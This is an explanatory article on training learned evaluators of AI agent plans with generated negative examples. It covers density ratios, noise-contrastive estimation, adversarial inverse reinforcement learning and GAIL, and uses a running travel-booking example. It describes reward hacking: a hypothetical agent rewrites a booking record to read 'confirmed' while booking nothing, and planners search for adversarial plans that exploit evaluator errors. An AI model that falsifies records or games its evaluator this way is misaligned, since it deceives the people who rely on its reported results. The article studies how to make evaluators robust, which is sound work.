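# Training learned evaluators of agent plans with generated negative examples

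## Plans, evaluators and generated negative examples

An AI agent carrying out a task with many steps, such as arranging a trip or running a laboratory procedure, can choose among many plans, most of them bad. In one common design, one component proposes plans and another, the evaluator, gives each plan a numerical score for how good it is. Engineers can write the scoring rule by hand for some tasks, but for most tasks nobody can write down everything that separates a good plan from a bad one, so developers train the evaluator on examples. Records of past work supply plans that people carried out, but they include few of the worst plans because people rarely try them. Developers therefore often have a model generate bad plans.

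### The basic terms, and an agent that books travel

A *plan* is a sequence of intended actions, sometimes with a prediction of what each action will do. Executing the plan, in the world or in a simulator, produces a *trajectory*, which consists of the actions and the agent's observations. *ARMAP* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a framework for training evaluators of language-model agents, uses the following notation. Given an instruction $x$, the plan is the action sequence $a_1, \dots, a_N$. The trajectory $h$ contains those $N$ actions and $N+1$ observations, one from before the first action and one from after each action. An *evaluator* is a trained model $R$ that returns a score, $r = R(x, h)$. It takes the instruction as an input because the same purchase can be right for one request and wrong for another. Evaluators are also called reward models, critics, verifiers or graders in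 the literature.

Suppose a company uses an agent to book business travel and asks it to get an employee from Manchester to Lisbon in time for a meeting on Tuesday afternoon. The agent can search for flights, reserve seats, pay, and write to the company's booking record. Its plans fall into four kinds.

| Kind | What the plan does | Among the company's past bookings? | Any good? |
|---|---|---|---|
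| A | Books a valid, cheap itinerary | Yes | Yes |
| B | Books a valid but dear itinerary | Yes | Passable |
| C | Books a connection that the traveller will miss | Now and then | No |
| D | Changes the booking record to read "confirmed" and books nothing | Never | No |

The company's past bookings are its *real plans*, the positive examples for training. A *negative* is a plan that the evaluator learns to score low, and the *generator* is whatever model produces the negatives. Plan D is hard to evaluate because the booking record shows a confirmed journey at no cost, which looks better than plan A to anyone judging by that record, and no past booking shows what such a plan is worth.

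### What the score is for

The *planner* is whatever proposes or searches for plans while the evaluator is in use, and it may or may not be the model that generated the negatives. Often a *world model* sits between the planner and the evaluator and predicts what the actions would lead to, so that the agent need not try them out. *A Path Towards Human-Level AI* (LeCun, 2022) describes an architecture in which an actor proposes a sequence of actions, a world model predicts the resulting states, and a cost module scores those states. The actor then adjusts the sequence to lower the cost, and the agent performs only the first action or the first few. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (Dawid and LeCun, 2023) divides the cost module into a fixed part and a trainable critic, which learns to predict future values of the fixed part. The critic is an evaluator in the sense used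 here. It can judge a plan only by what the world model predicts. If the prediction covers the booking record but not whether the airline has issued a ticket, the critic cannot distinguish plan A from plan D.

An agent can use scores to choose among plans. The simplest method is best-of-N: the planner produces N candidates independently, and the agent keeps the one with the highest score. Tree search concentrates the same effort on extending partial plans that have scored well or that it has hardly explored. Chen and colleagues tested both methods on an online-shopping task, a set of simulated science experiments and an arithmetic puzzle, with at most ten trajectories per task on the first two and a hundred on the puzzle. A small planner, Phi3.8B, averaged 15.2 points with plain sampling, 26.5 with best-of-N and 30.0 with tree search. The much larger Llama70B averaged 38.0, 46.1 and 49.3,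 respectively.

This arrangement is based on the premise that judging a plan is easier than making one. To support it, Chen and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model to act directly, and it scored 18.6 on the science tasks. When an evaluator built on the same model guided Phi3.8B through tree search, the score was 28.3. This result fits the premise but is weak evidence for it. The comparison is not quite even, since the guided system also had a separate planner and up to ten attempts at each task, and it scored only 20.0 with best-of-N in place of tree search.

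The other use of a score is to train the planner. LeCun's design does this indirectly. The agent first plans slowly, using the world model and the cost module, and then trains a fast policy to output the actions that the slow search found. Reinforcement learning is more direct and adjusts the planner so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. *Encouraging Good Processes Without the Need for Good Answers* (2025) describes a language-model planner trained by reinforcement learning on a score for the completeness of its tool use, with no reward for a correct final answer. Its action performance was 8% to 12% higher than that of a planner trained end to end.

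Turner and Baker (2022), in *Don't Design Agents Which Exploit Adversarial Inputs*, call the planner an actor and the evaluator a grader. They object to building an agent whose main aim is a high grade, because such an agent searches for *adversarial plans*, which score high through an error in the evaluator. They do not object to using a grader to train a network.

### Why real plans alone do not suffice

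Suppose the company trains its evaluator only on past bookings. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the training penalty for each real plan is 1 minus its score. An evaluator that returns 1 for every input has a penalty of zero, the lowest possible. But it also gives plans A, B, C and D the same score, so the planner can't use the scores to choose between them. Adding more bookings doesn't help, because the penalty for this evaluator stays at zero.

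The problem and its remedy are usually described in terms of energy. *A Tutorial on Energy-Based Learning* (LeCun, Chopra and colleagues, 2006) defines energy as a number that measures how badly an answer fits an input, so low energy means a good fit. An evaluator's score is therefore an energy with the sign reversed. Making a decision means searching for the answer with the lowest energy. Training minimises a different quantity, the loss, which measures how badly the whole energy function behaves on the training examples. If the energy is pictured as a landscape over all possible plans, training shapes the landscape and planning searches for its lowest point.

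CBLL's *Energy-Based Models*, a web page from LeCun's laboratory at New York University, shows what happens when training only lowers the energy of correct examples. Two networks are trained to learn the relation $y = x^2$ from sample pairs. One reads $x$, the other reads $y$, and the energy is the distance between their outputs. Training lowers the average squared energy of the sample pairs. Both networks learn to ignore their inputs and return the same constant, so the energy surface is flat and every $y$ fits every $x$ equally well. The researchers then changed the loss so that, for each $x$, it also raised the energy of one wrong answer, the lowest-energy $y$ at least 0.3 away from the right one. With this change, the surface took the correct shape.

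Some models cannot collapse in this way. An ordinary regression network outputs a single prediction, and its energy is the distance from that prediction, so moving the low-energy region to one place automatically raises the energy elsewhere. However, such a network allows only one best answer for each input. According to Dawid and LeCun, every model that allows several good answers to the same input can collapse. A plan evaluator is normally such a model, since two flights at the same fare may suit the traveller equally well. *Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (2026) likewise describes lowering the energy of a training pair as straightforward, and stopping the low-energy region from spreading over everything as the hard part.

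### What negatives add

Negatives tell the training procedure where to raise the ground. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, show that most methods for training energy functions share one gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{p \sim \text{real}}\left[\nabla_\theta E_\theta(p)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{p \sim q}\left[\nabla_\theta E_\theta(p)\right]$$

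Here $p$ is a plan, $E_\theta(p)$ its energy, $\theta$ the evaluator's adjustable parameters, and $q$ the source of the negatives. Training moves against the gradient, so each step lowers the average energy of real plans and raises the average energy of plans from $q$. The methods differ mainly in their choice of $q$. In maximum likelihood, the standard way of fitting a probability distribution, $q$ is the distribution defined by the current energy function. Sampling from that distribution takes a lot of computation, so most of the other methods use a source that requires less.

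A common loss for evaluators works on pairs. For a positive trajectory $h^+$ and a negative $h^-$ under the same instruction, Chen and colleagues minimise

$$-\log \sigma\left(R(x, h^+) - R(x, h^-)\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

The loss now penalizes an evaluator that gives everything the same score. The score difference is then 0, and because $\sigma(0)$ is one half, the loss is about 0.69 on every pair. The loss falls to about 0.13 if the positive example scores 2 points higher than the negative, and rises to about 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. Adding 100 to every score doesn't change the loss, because the formula uses only the difference between scores.

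Energies are in arbitrary units, as LeCun and colleagues point out, and two separately trained evaluators need not share a scale. This hardly matters when picking the best of ten itineraries, because only the order of the scores counts. But an agent that must also recognise when all ten are bad, and book none of them, has to compare a score with a fixed threshold. Their tutorial treats this as a separate task, detection, which requires training to make the scores themselves meaningful.

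Negatives cannot cover the whole space of plans. A plan of ten steps with twenty options at each step already has about ten trillion versions. Dawid and LeCun consider this the main weakness of training with negatives, since the number of points whose energy must be raised can grow exponentially with the dimension of the data. They favour methods that use no negatives and instead limit how much of the space can have low energy. When negatives are used, the result depends on where they fall. Suppose the company's negatives are all of kinds B and C. Training then does not act directly on the energy of plan D, and its score depends on how the network generalises from bookings quite unlike it. LeCun (2005) acknowledged in lecture slides that a model may give low energy to regions far from the data, but considered this tolerable as long as the search for low-energy answers never finds them.

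### Real or generated, good or bad

Training plans can be labelled by origin (real or generated) or by quality (good or bad), and the two are easy to confuse. A *discriminator* is an evaluator trained only on labels of origin. It essentially learns a *density ratio*, which is how much more probable a plan is among the real plans than among the generated ones. The two labellings agree when real plans are good and generated plans are bad, which is often roughly true but never guaranteed. If the generator produces a valid, cheap trip to Lisbon, labelling by origin makes it a negative, called a *mislabelled good plan*. Conversely, a past booking with a missed connection counts as a positive because somebody really made it.

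Many evaluators are trained entirely on generated examples. *Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning via Reward-Guided Dual-Phase Search* (2025) describes one for mathematical reasoning. A language model wrote five continuations from each intermediate step it had produced, and the step counted as positive if at least one continuation reached the correct answer. This rule also accepts a poor step if one continuation happens to recover from it. In ARMAP, an agent explores the environment, a language model then writes an instruction that the resulting trajectory fulfils, and the pair becomes a positive example.

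Labels of worth are harder to get, because someone or something has to judge each plan. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of paired trajectories from agents that use software tools. Three language models scored each trajectory from 1 to 5, and each pair contains one trajectory with a higher median score and one with a lower. As a check, two people independently chose the better trajectory in a subset of pairs. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.86 for cases about refusing unsafe requests and 0.71 for complex planning, the lowest of the four categories. A label of origin requires no such judgment and is always correct about where a plan came from, which explains much of its appeal.

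Negatives come from four sources:

- *Natural failures* are attempts in which an agent tried to do the task and went wrong, such as an itinerary that leaves twenty minutes to change planes in Madrid.
- *Edited copies* start from a good plan and spoil something in it, as when Chen and colleagues changed actions in successful trajectories and ran the altered versions.
- *Samples from a model* serve as negatives simply because a model produced them, whether or not anyone has checked that they are bad.
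- *Plans found by search* are bad plans to which the evaluator currently gives high scores, the extreme case being what LeCun and colleagues call the "most offending incorrect answer".

Developers mix these sources. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, 70% of the trajectories, good and bad together, came from ordinary agent runs, and the rest came from edits by language models or fixed rules. The edits were mainly meant to produce *hard negatives*, bad plans that differ little from good ones. For the travel agent, changing the fare or connection time in a plan of kind A yields any number of plans of kinds B and C. A plan of kind D enters the training set only if someone thinks of it beforehand, a model happens to produce it, or a search against the evaluator finds it.

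## What an evaluator trained on real and generated plans measures

A discriminator learns only from labels that mark each plan as real or generated. Given unlimited examples and a network that can represent any function, statistical theory predicts the score it should learn to give each plan. Whether that score is related to the plan's quality depends on further assumptions about the people who made the real plans, the generator and the training data.

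### The best possible discriminator

Let $h$ be a plan, $p(h)$ its probability among the real plans, $q(h)$ its probability under the generator, and $k$ the number of negatives in training for each real plan. The discriminator outputs a number $D(h)$ between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that $h$ is real. The usual loss penalises low outputs on real plans and high outputs on generated ones:

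$$\mathcal{L}(D) = \mathbb{E}_{h \sim p}\left[-\log D(h)\right] + k\,\mathbb{E}_{h \sim q}\left[-\log\left(1 - D(h)\right)\right]$$

A discriminator of unrestricted form can take any value at one plan without affecting its value at another, so the loss can be minimised plan by plan. A single plan contributes $-p(h)\log D(h) - k\,q(h)\log(1 - D(h))$. Setting the derivative with respect to $D(h)$ to zero gives $p(h)/D(h) = k\,q(h)/(1 - D(h))$, and therefore

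$$D^*(h) = \frac{p(h)}{p(h) + k\,q(h)}.$$

To see why this makes sense, mix the real plans with $k$ times as many generated ones and pick out every copy of $h$. $D^*(h)$ is the share of those copies that people made. The log-odds of this share are

$$\log\frac{D^*(h)}{1 - D^*(h)} = \log p(h) - \log q(h) - \log k,$$

which is the logarithm of the density ratio, shifted by a constant. Most networks compute the log-odds in their last layer before squashing them into a probability, so they make a convenient score. Changing $k$ moves every score by the same amount and leaves the ranking as it was.

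This result became well known through generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator and a discriminator train against each other. *Distribution Matching Distillation for Continuous Diffusion Language Models* (2026) proves it again for a text generator. Its training procedure adds Gaussian noise to both real and generated samples, so neither density is zero anywhere and the ratio always exists. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), an introduction to GANs, explains why nonzero densities matter. Training never includes a point where both densities are zero, so the discriminator's behaviour there is undefined.

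Nobody has the optimal discriminator in practice, so *Improved generator objectives for GANs* (2016) approximates it with the current, partly trained one. *Subsampling Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) points out that discriminators trained with other losses may not yield a density ratio at all.

### One set of bookings, two generators

Suppose that 60% of the company's past bookings are of kind A (valid and cheap), 35% are of kind B (valid but expensive), 5% are of kind C (with a connection the traveller will miss), and none are of kind D (a falsified booking record). For simplicity, we treat each kind as a single plan and use one negative per real plan, so $k = 1$ and $\log k = 0$. The table gives the ideal log-odds for two generators.

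| Plan | Share of real plans | Share under first generator | Log-odds | Share under second generator | Log-odds | Log-odds plus $\log q$, either generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.09 | −0.51 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 1.95 | −1.05 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.40 | −2.08 | 0.40 | −2.08 | −3.00 |
| D | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0 | undefined | undefined |

The evaluator ranks the two plans correctly when trained with the first generator, but with the second it scores plan B far above plan A, and an agent that keeps the highest-scoring itinerary will buy the expensive ticket. The company's bookings are the same in both cases. The second generator makes few expensive bookings, so an expensive booking is strong evidence that a person made it.

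Adding $\log q$ to each score removes the generator's influence and leaves $\log p$, as the last column shows. This doesn't help with plan D, which is absent from the training data, so $p$ and $q$ are both 0 and the ideal log-odds are undefined. If even one in a hundred generated plans falsified the record, $q$ would be 0.01, $p$ would still be 0, and the ideal log-odds would be minus infinity.

### Dividing out the generator

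Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2012), in *Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models, with Applications to Natural Image Statistics*, turned this correction into a way of estimating probabilities. Their starting point is a model that gives each data point a score $f(h)$ whose exponentials do not sum to 1. Normally one would divide by their sum, the *partition function* $Z$, but that sum runs over every possible plan. Noise-contrastive estimation avoids the sum. It generates "noise" from a distribution $q$ with a known formula and trains a classifier to tell data from noise, with the classifier's log-odds set to

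$$f(h) + c - \log q(h) - \log k.$$

Here $c$ is a learned parameter. Comparing this with the optimal log-odds shows that $f(h) + c$ must equal $\log p(h)$ at the optimum, so training gives $c = -\log Z$ without computing the sum. Maximum likelihood cannot learn $c$ this way because raising $c$ raises the apparent probability of every data point without limit. In the classifier, raising $c$ also raises the predicted probability that noise samples are data, which the loss penalises.

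Gutmann and Hyvärinen proved that the ideal objective has a single optimum, at $\log p$, if $q$ is nonzero wherever $p$ is. They also proved that the estimate converges to the true distribution as the data grow, provided the model can represent that distribution. They recommend choosing noise that is easy to sample, has a formula for its log-density and resembles the data in some respect. If the noise is very different from the data, a classifier can separate the two without learning much about either.

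### Ranking a real plan against its negatives

An evaluator usually scores plans for a given instruction $x$, and the probabilities then depend on $x$. Ma and Collins (2018), in *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models*, compared the yes-or-no classifier above with a ranking version. For one real plan $h_0$ and $K$ negatives $h_1, \dots, h_K$, all for the same instruction, the ranking loss is

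$$-\log \frac{\exp\left(s(x, h_0) - \log q(h_0)\right)}{\sum_{j=0}^{K} \exp\left(s(x, h_j) - \log q(h_j)\right)},$$

where $s$ is the model's score. The fraction is the probability that the model gives to the first plan being the real one among the $K + 1$. With $K = 1$ this becomes the pairwise loss that Chen and colleagues used for ARMAP, with their score $R$ in place of $s - \log q$. Hence an evaluator that minimises the pairwise loss without any $\log q$ term learns $\log p - \log q$, plus a constant that may differ from one instruction to the next. This holds when the negatives are independent of the positives. Many of ARMAP's negatives are edited copies of its positives, so the formula does not carry over exactly.

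The constant explains the difference between the two versions. Suppose Lisbon has two equally suitable flights and London has forty, and employees choose among them at random. Each Lisbon flight then has a log-probability of −0.69 and each London flight −3.69, although both are good choices. The ranking loss only compares plans for the same instruction, so any shift common to all the London flights cancels, whereas the classifier has to get the absolute level right for every instruction.

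Ma and Collins showed that the ranking version converges to the right conditional probabilities even when the partition function varies with the instruction. The classifier is guaranteed to do so only if the partition function is constant or the model is flexible enough to absorb the variation. This difference may matter less in practice. In *A fast and simple algorithm for training neural probabilistic language models*, Mnih and Teh (2013) first used a separate normalising constant for each context, then found that learning worked just as well with all of them fixed at 1.

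### From frequent to good

Up to this point the score has measured frequency. *Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to infer from behaviour what the person behaving was trying to achieve. Its maximum-entropy form assumes that, for a given instruction, the probability of a plan rises exponentially with its worth $R$:

$$p(h \mid x) = \frac{\exp R(x, h)}{Z(x)}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad R(x, h) = \log p(h \mid x) + \log Z(x).$$

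Under this assumption, people choose the best plan most often, and the worse a plan is, the less often they choose it. The company's bookings then imply that plan A is worth 0.54 more than plan B and 2.48 more than plan C, in units that have no meaning outside the model.

Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, built this assumption into the discriminator. Instead of letting a network output $D$ freely, they fixed its form, here with one negative per real plan and a single instruction:

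$$D(h) = \frac{\frac{1}{Z}\exp R(h)}{\frac{1}{Z}\exp R(h) + q(h)}$$

The code change is small. The network computes $R$, the program subtracts $\log q$ before the final sigmoid, and $-\log Z$ becomes a trainable bias. (The original formulation uses the cost, $-R$.) The best $R$ no longer depends on the generator, because the discriminator is optimal exactly when $\exp(R)/Z$ equals $p$.

With this discriminator, adversarial training and maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning turn out to be the same optimisation. Let $\mu$ be an equal mixture of real and generated plans and $m(h) = \frac{1}{2}\exp(R(h))/Z + \frac{1}{2}q(h)$ the model's estimate of its density. The value of $Z$ that minimises the discriminator's loss is

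$$Z = \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \mu}\left[\frac{\exp R(h)}{m(h)}\right],$$

which estimates the sum over all plans from the training plans alone. Dividing by $m$ corrects for the fact that some plans turn up in the mixture more readily than others. Next comes the gradient of the loss with respect to the evaluator's parameters:

$$-\mathbb{E}_{h \sim p}\left[\nabla R(h)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \mu}\left[\frac{\exp(R(h))/Z}{m(h)}\,\nabla R(h)\right]$$

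The weights in the second term let samples from the mixture replace samples from the distribution that $R$ defines. This is therefore the maximum-likelihood gradient, with generated plans used in place of samples that would be hard to obtain. The generator's loss equals the average of $-R$ over its plans, minus the entropy of those plans, plus a constant. Training thus pushes the generator toward plans with high estimated worth while keeping them varied, as it does for the policy in maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning.

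Finn and colleagues argue that a discriminator is useful because a flexible scoring function is much easier to design than an equally flexible generator. They acknowledge that the method needs $q(h)$ as a number, and that a generator that can supply it could learn from the real plans directly by maximum likelihood, with no discriminator. But a weak generator fitted by maximum likelihood spreads its probability over all the kinds of real plan and over the poor plans in between, whereas one trained against a score concentrates on plans that score well.

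Their derivation concerns whole trajectories. When Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried that version, the discriminator overfitted easily and gave the generator a poor training signal. On a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", the resulting agent scored 460.6, against 1537.9 for the expert whose behaviour it had to match. Their own method, AIRL, scores single steps. With $s$ for the current state, $a$ for the action and $\pi(a \mid s)$ for the generator's probability of taking it, the discriminator is

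$$D(s, a) = \frac{\exp f(s, a)}{\exp f(s, a) + \pi(a \mid s)},$$

and the generator receives the log-odds, $f(s, a) - \log \pi(a \mid s)$, as its reward. This version scored 1238.6 on the ant.

The function $f$ that AIRL recovers in this form is the logarithm of the expert's probability of taking each action. In the maximum-entropy model, this equals the action's *advantage*, which is how much better the action is than the state's overall value. Advantages depend on the circumstances in which the expert acted. Suppose the company's employees always fly to Lisbon through Amsterdam because there is no direct flight. An evaluator that scores their actions will learn to favour Amsterdam and will keep favouring it after an airline opens a direct route. Fu and colleagues therefore split $f$ into a part that depends only on the state and a correction for what each state leads to. They proved that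 the first part matches the true reward up to a constant if the environment is deterministic and the true reward also depends only on the state.

They tested this by learning a reward from an intact ant and then disabling and shrinking two of its legs. An agent trained on the state-only reward learned to crawl and scored 130.3. A policy copied from the intact ant scored −58.8, and an agent trained on the true reward scored 315.5. So the learned reward captured some, but far from all, of what the expert was trying to do.

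### Imitation, and a discriminator that goes flat

The best-known method of this family aims only to produce a policy that behaves like the expert, not to recover worth. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) describes behaviour by its *occupancy measure*, which records how often a policy visits each combination of state and action. The paper shows that, without any restriction on the costs, inverse reinforcement learning followed by reinforcement learning yields a policy whose occupancy measure equals the expert's. The costs are the dual variables that enforce this equality in the optimisation.

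Exact matching is impractical with a finite number of demonstrations, so their algorithm, GAIL, minimises a distance between the two occupancy measures. An ordinary discriminator estimates this distance. With one negative per positive, the lowest loss a discriminator can reach is $2\log 2$, or about 1.39, minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence between real and generated behaviour, as Ho and Ermon define it. This divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. For the travel company's first generator, the lowest loss is 1.18, so the divergence is 0.21. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026), a study of imitation among several agents, restates the GAIL objective as this divergence minus a bonus for varied behaviour.

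GAIL imitates experts well. On simulated control tasks, it almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. On a humanoid body it matched the expert, while supervised copying of the expert's actions never exceeded 60%. But these figures measure the generator. Once the generator matches the real data, $p = q$ and $D^* = \frac{1}{2}$ for every plan. If the travel generator made 60% A, 35% B and 5% C, all three log-odds would be zero, and the missed connection would score as high as the cheap, valid trip. Fu and colleagues call the GAIL discriminator unsuitable as a reward for this reason. Finn and colleagues note that GAIL's users discard the discriminator and keep the policy.

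Dai, Almahairi and colleagues (2017), in *Calibrating Energy-Based Generative Adversarial Networks*, explain why the discriminator must end up scoring all samples equally. If the generator matches the data but the discriminator still scores some samples above others, the generator moves towards the high-scoring samples and no longer matches the data. To prevent this, they add a term to the generator's objective, such as a reward for entropy, that cancels the pull of the scores when the generator matches the data. The discriminator's cost for a sample, which is the negative of its score, can then settle at $-\log p$ plus a constant, where $p$ is the data density. Adding the entropy term to the original GAN objective does not produce both a generator that matches the data and a discriminator with this cost, so they also replaced the classification loss.

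The discriminators of Finn and colleagues and of Fu and colleagues also output one half at the end of training. They remain useful because $R$ or $f$ is stored separately from $q$, and the constant output forces $R$ or $f$ to equal the log-probability of the real behaviour. An ordinary discriminator, by contrast, cannot rank plans at the end of successful training. Before then, its ranking depends on which plans the generator still makes too often or too rarely.

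### The inference from "real" to "good"

The argument that such an evaluator measures quality has four premises:

1. People choose plans with a probability that rises exponentially with the plans' worth.
2. The developers know $q$ and remove it from the score.
3. The training plans cover the kinds of plan that the evaluator will later score.
4. The network can represent the resulting function, and training finds it.

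If all four conditions hold, the score equals worth plus a constant that depends only on the instruction. If only the second fails, the score equals worth minus $\log q$, so the order of the plans depends on the generator, as in the travel table.

The first premise is stronger than an agent needs to pick the best of several plans. To rank plans correctly, it is enough that better plans are more common. The exponential form matters only when the agent needs to know how much better one plan is than another. Even the weaker premise is doubtful, because the frequency of a mistake depends on how easy it is to make as well as how serious it is. If a booking website lists tight connections first, kind C might rise to 30% of the company's bookings while kind B falls to 20%. The evaluator would then rank a missed flight above an expensive one.

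Rare good plans cause the opposite error. Suppose one employee in a thousand has discovered an itinerary through a small airport that costs half as much as any other. Its log-probability is −6.9, below the missed connection's −3.0. The model of choice assigns low value to rare plans, although this one is rare because few employees know about it. The evaluator can therefore recognise a typical good plan but has no basis for recognising one that is better than what people usually do. Leaving $\log q$ in the score does not fix this. If the generator produced the itinerary once in ten thousand plans, its log-odds would be 2.3, above every other plan in the table, but only because the generator is even less likely than people to find it.

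The result also depends on how finely one divides plans. Suppose kind A consists of twelve cheap itineraries, each with 5% of bookings, and kind B is a single expensive flight with 35%. The expensive flight scores higher than each cheap one, even though most people prefer to fly cheaply. Someone who first decides to fly cheaply and then picks any cheap flight does not follow the exponential rule over individual itineraries.

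The experiments above provide little evidence on any of this. Ho and Ermon, and Fu and colleagues, took their demonstrations from agents trained by reinforcement learning on the true reward. These agents were trained to choose well and come close to doing so, so recovering their reward doesn't show that the method would recover the aims of hurried employees using a poor booking website.

### Where the generator, the coverage and the model fall short

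The second premise is easiest to satisfy when a single language model writes the negatives, since it assigns a probability to every text it produces. Even then, the same plan can have many wordings, and the probability of one wording is not the probability of the plan. Many training sets also combine model samples with edited copies and with plans found by search, whose probabilities may have no formula. Finn and colleagues note that when training reuses samples from earlier versions of a generator, $q$ must be the density of the combined pool. A developer who mixes sources would similarly need the density for every source. Any error in estimating $\log q$ carries over in full to the corrected score, so overstating it by 2 for some kind of plan raises that plan's score by 2.

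The third premise fails for plan D. Gutmann and Hyvärinen's theorem requires $q$ to be nonzero wherever $p$ is. The travel example meets this condition because the generator makes plans of all three kinds that people make. That is sufficient for estimating $p$, but a planner may propose something that neither people nor the generator produced. Dai and colleagues reach a similar result through a different analysis, in which a sample outside the real data carries an additional cost that can be zero but not negative.

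A generator that can produce plan D may do so too rarely to help. If it produces plan D once in a million plans, a training set of ten thousand negatives will contain 0.01 examples of it on average, so the set will almost certainly contain none.

For the fourth premise, suppose the evaluator receives only the fare and the total travel time, and that plans A and C are identical in both, so it has to give them the same score. With the first generator, A and C together make up 65% of real plans and 70% of generated ones, so both get log-odds of −0.07, below plan B's 0.15. The good itineraries score lower than they otherwise would because the evaluator cannot distinguish them from the ones with missed connections.

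Knowing $q$ does not fully protect such a restricted model. Mnih and Teh point out that if no setting of a model's parameters gives the true distribution, the best setting depends on the noise. The gradient of the noise-contrastive loss multiplies the error at each point by

$$\frac{k\,q(h)}{p_\theta(h) + k\,q(h)},$$

where $p_\theta$ is the model's estimate. Errors therefore count for little where the generator rarely goes.

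In tests on newspaper text, Mnih and Teh compared noise words drawn uniformly from the vocabulary with noise words drawn at their actual frequencies. They measured perplexity, the geometric average of one over the probability given to each correct word, so lower is better. With one noise word per real word, perplexity was 291.0 for uniform noise and 192.5 for realistic noise. With a hundred, it was 173.2 for uniform noise and 159.1 for realistic noise. This shows that the choice of generator still matters at realistic sample sizes, even when the formula for $q$ is correct. The comparison does not isolate the effect of a restricted model, because few and unsuitable noise samples also make the estimates less precise.

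### Good plans with a bad label

The generators in the travel table often produce plan A, a good plan that is then mislabelled. In the ideal case, these wrong labels do no harm by themselves as long as people choose plan A more often than the generator does. For example, the first generator produces plan A 30% of the time, and the discriminator still gives it a two-thirds chance of being real.

The scores become misleading when the generator improves. Suppose it now makes 80% A, 15% B and 5% C, which is better than the company's own record. The log-odds fall to −0.29 for plan A, and are 0.85 for plan B and 0 for plan C. The missed connection now scores higher than the cheap, valid trip because the generator makes more cheap, valid trips than people do.

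*Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (Xu and Denil, 2019) identifies another problem that limited data cause in GAIL. Early in training the agent fails, so the discriminator can distinguish it from the expert by their results. As the agent improves, that difference disappears, and the discriminator comes to rely on irrelevant details, such as the lighting in camera images. An evaluator of travel plans might similarly rely on how dates are formatted.

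Their solution is to treat generated behaviour as *unlabelled*, an unknown mixture of good and bad, and to train the discriminator to separate success from failure. Let $\eta$ be the fraction of generated plans that are good. With labels for everything, the loss would be $\eta$ times the average of $-\log D$ on good plans plus $1 - \eta$ times the average of $-\log(1 - D)$ on bad ones. The bad plans have no labels of their own, but their total penalty equals the penalty over all generated plans minus the part due to the good ones. Using real plans to estimate that part gives

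$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{h \sim p}\left[-\log D(h)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{h \sim q}\left[-\log(1 - D(h))\right] - \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{h \sim p}\left[-\log(1 - D(h))\right].$$

The last two terms together estimate a penalty on bad plans, whose true value cannot be negative. A deep network can still push the estimate below zero by memorising the training examples, so Xu and Denil set a lower bound on it.

Minimising this loss plan by plan, as before, gives $D(h) = \eta\,p(h)/q(h)$ wherever that is at most 1, so the ideal score is still a density ratio. Suppose a generator books exactly as the company's people do half the time and books a missed connection the other half. An ordinary discriminator gives plans A and B 0.67 each and plan C 0.09. The corrected one, with $\eta = 0.5$, gives 1, 1 and 0.05. The correction raises plans A and B to the maximum score but doesn't change how the kinds of plan rank.

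The correction also assumes that the good plans among the generated ones have the same distribution as the real plans. The generator that makes 80% A violates this assumption. With $\eta = 0.4$, close to the largest value for which the formula applies to all three kinds, plan A scores 0.30, plan B 0.93 and plan C 0.40, so the valid, cheap trip (A) is still last. In the ideal case, then, the correction changes the scores but not their order, and any improvement in ranking must come from how it affects learning from limited data.

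The 2019 experiments did show such improvements. They used a simulated walker and robot arm, with evaluators that judged camera images. On the walking task, every method came close to the expert. On the task of lifting an object, GAIL without safeguards failed from the start. GAIL with altered training images did better, and the corrected version learned faster still and came close to the expert. On the task of stacking one cube on another, the corrected version beat GAIL by a wide margin but did not reach the best possible performance.

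The discriminators' outputs support Xu and Denil's diagnosis. On the lifting task, GAIL's discriminator kept recognising the demonstrations it had trained on but accepted fewer and fewer unseen expert demonstrations. The corrected discriminator accepted all the demonstrations of both kinds and still rejected the failures. In another test, the surrounding objects had different shapes in the demonstrations than in the agent's own environment, so the discriminator could easily tell the demonstrations from the agent's attempts. The corrected methods again did better.

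Xu and Denil also applied the loss to coverage, using a separate reward model trained on states with known rewards. They trained a discriminator with those states as the positives and the agent's experience as the unlabelled set. The agent received no reward for any state the discriminator classified as unreliable. In the lifting task, the original reward model kept giving high scores after the arm dropped the object with its gripper out of the camera's view. The combined system stopped the reward as soon as the gripper left the camera's view.

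The fraction $\eta$ is the method's weak point. It should rise as the generator improves, but Xu and Denil kept it fixed, as did *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020), which used the same loss on stored data with $\eta = 0.5$. On the lifting task, the discriminator classified everything as a failure when $\eta$ was too low and as a success when it was too high. Xu and Denil found the best value by trying several and comparing the results, which requires an independent way to tell whether the agent has succeeded.

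## How closely the generated plans must match the real ones

A discriminator can learn the density ratio with almost any generator if it has unlimited examples, but with a limited number, its scores depend heavily on which plans the generator makes. If the negatives are too unlike the real plans, the discriminator can separate the two by some superficial difference and learn little about quality. If they are too similar, they leave out the strange plans that a planner may propose later.

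### Overlap and coverage

An evaluator encounters plans from three distributions. Real plans follow $p$, training negatives follow $q$, and the plans that the planner proposes once the evaluator is in use follow $u$. Since the planner need not be the generator of the negatives and may search for high scores, $u$ can differ from both $p$ and $q$.

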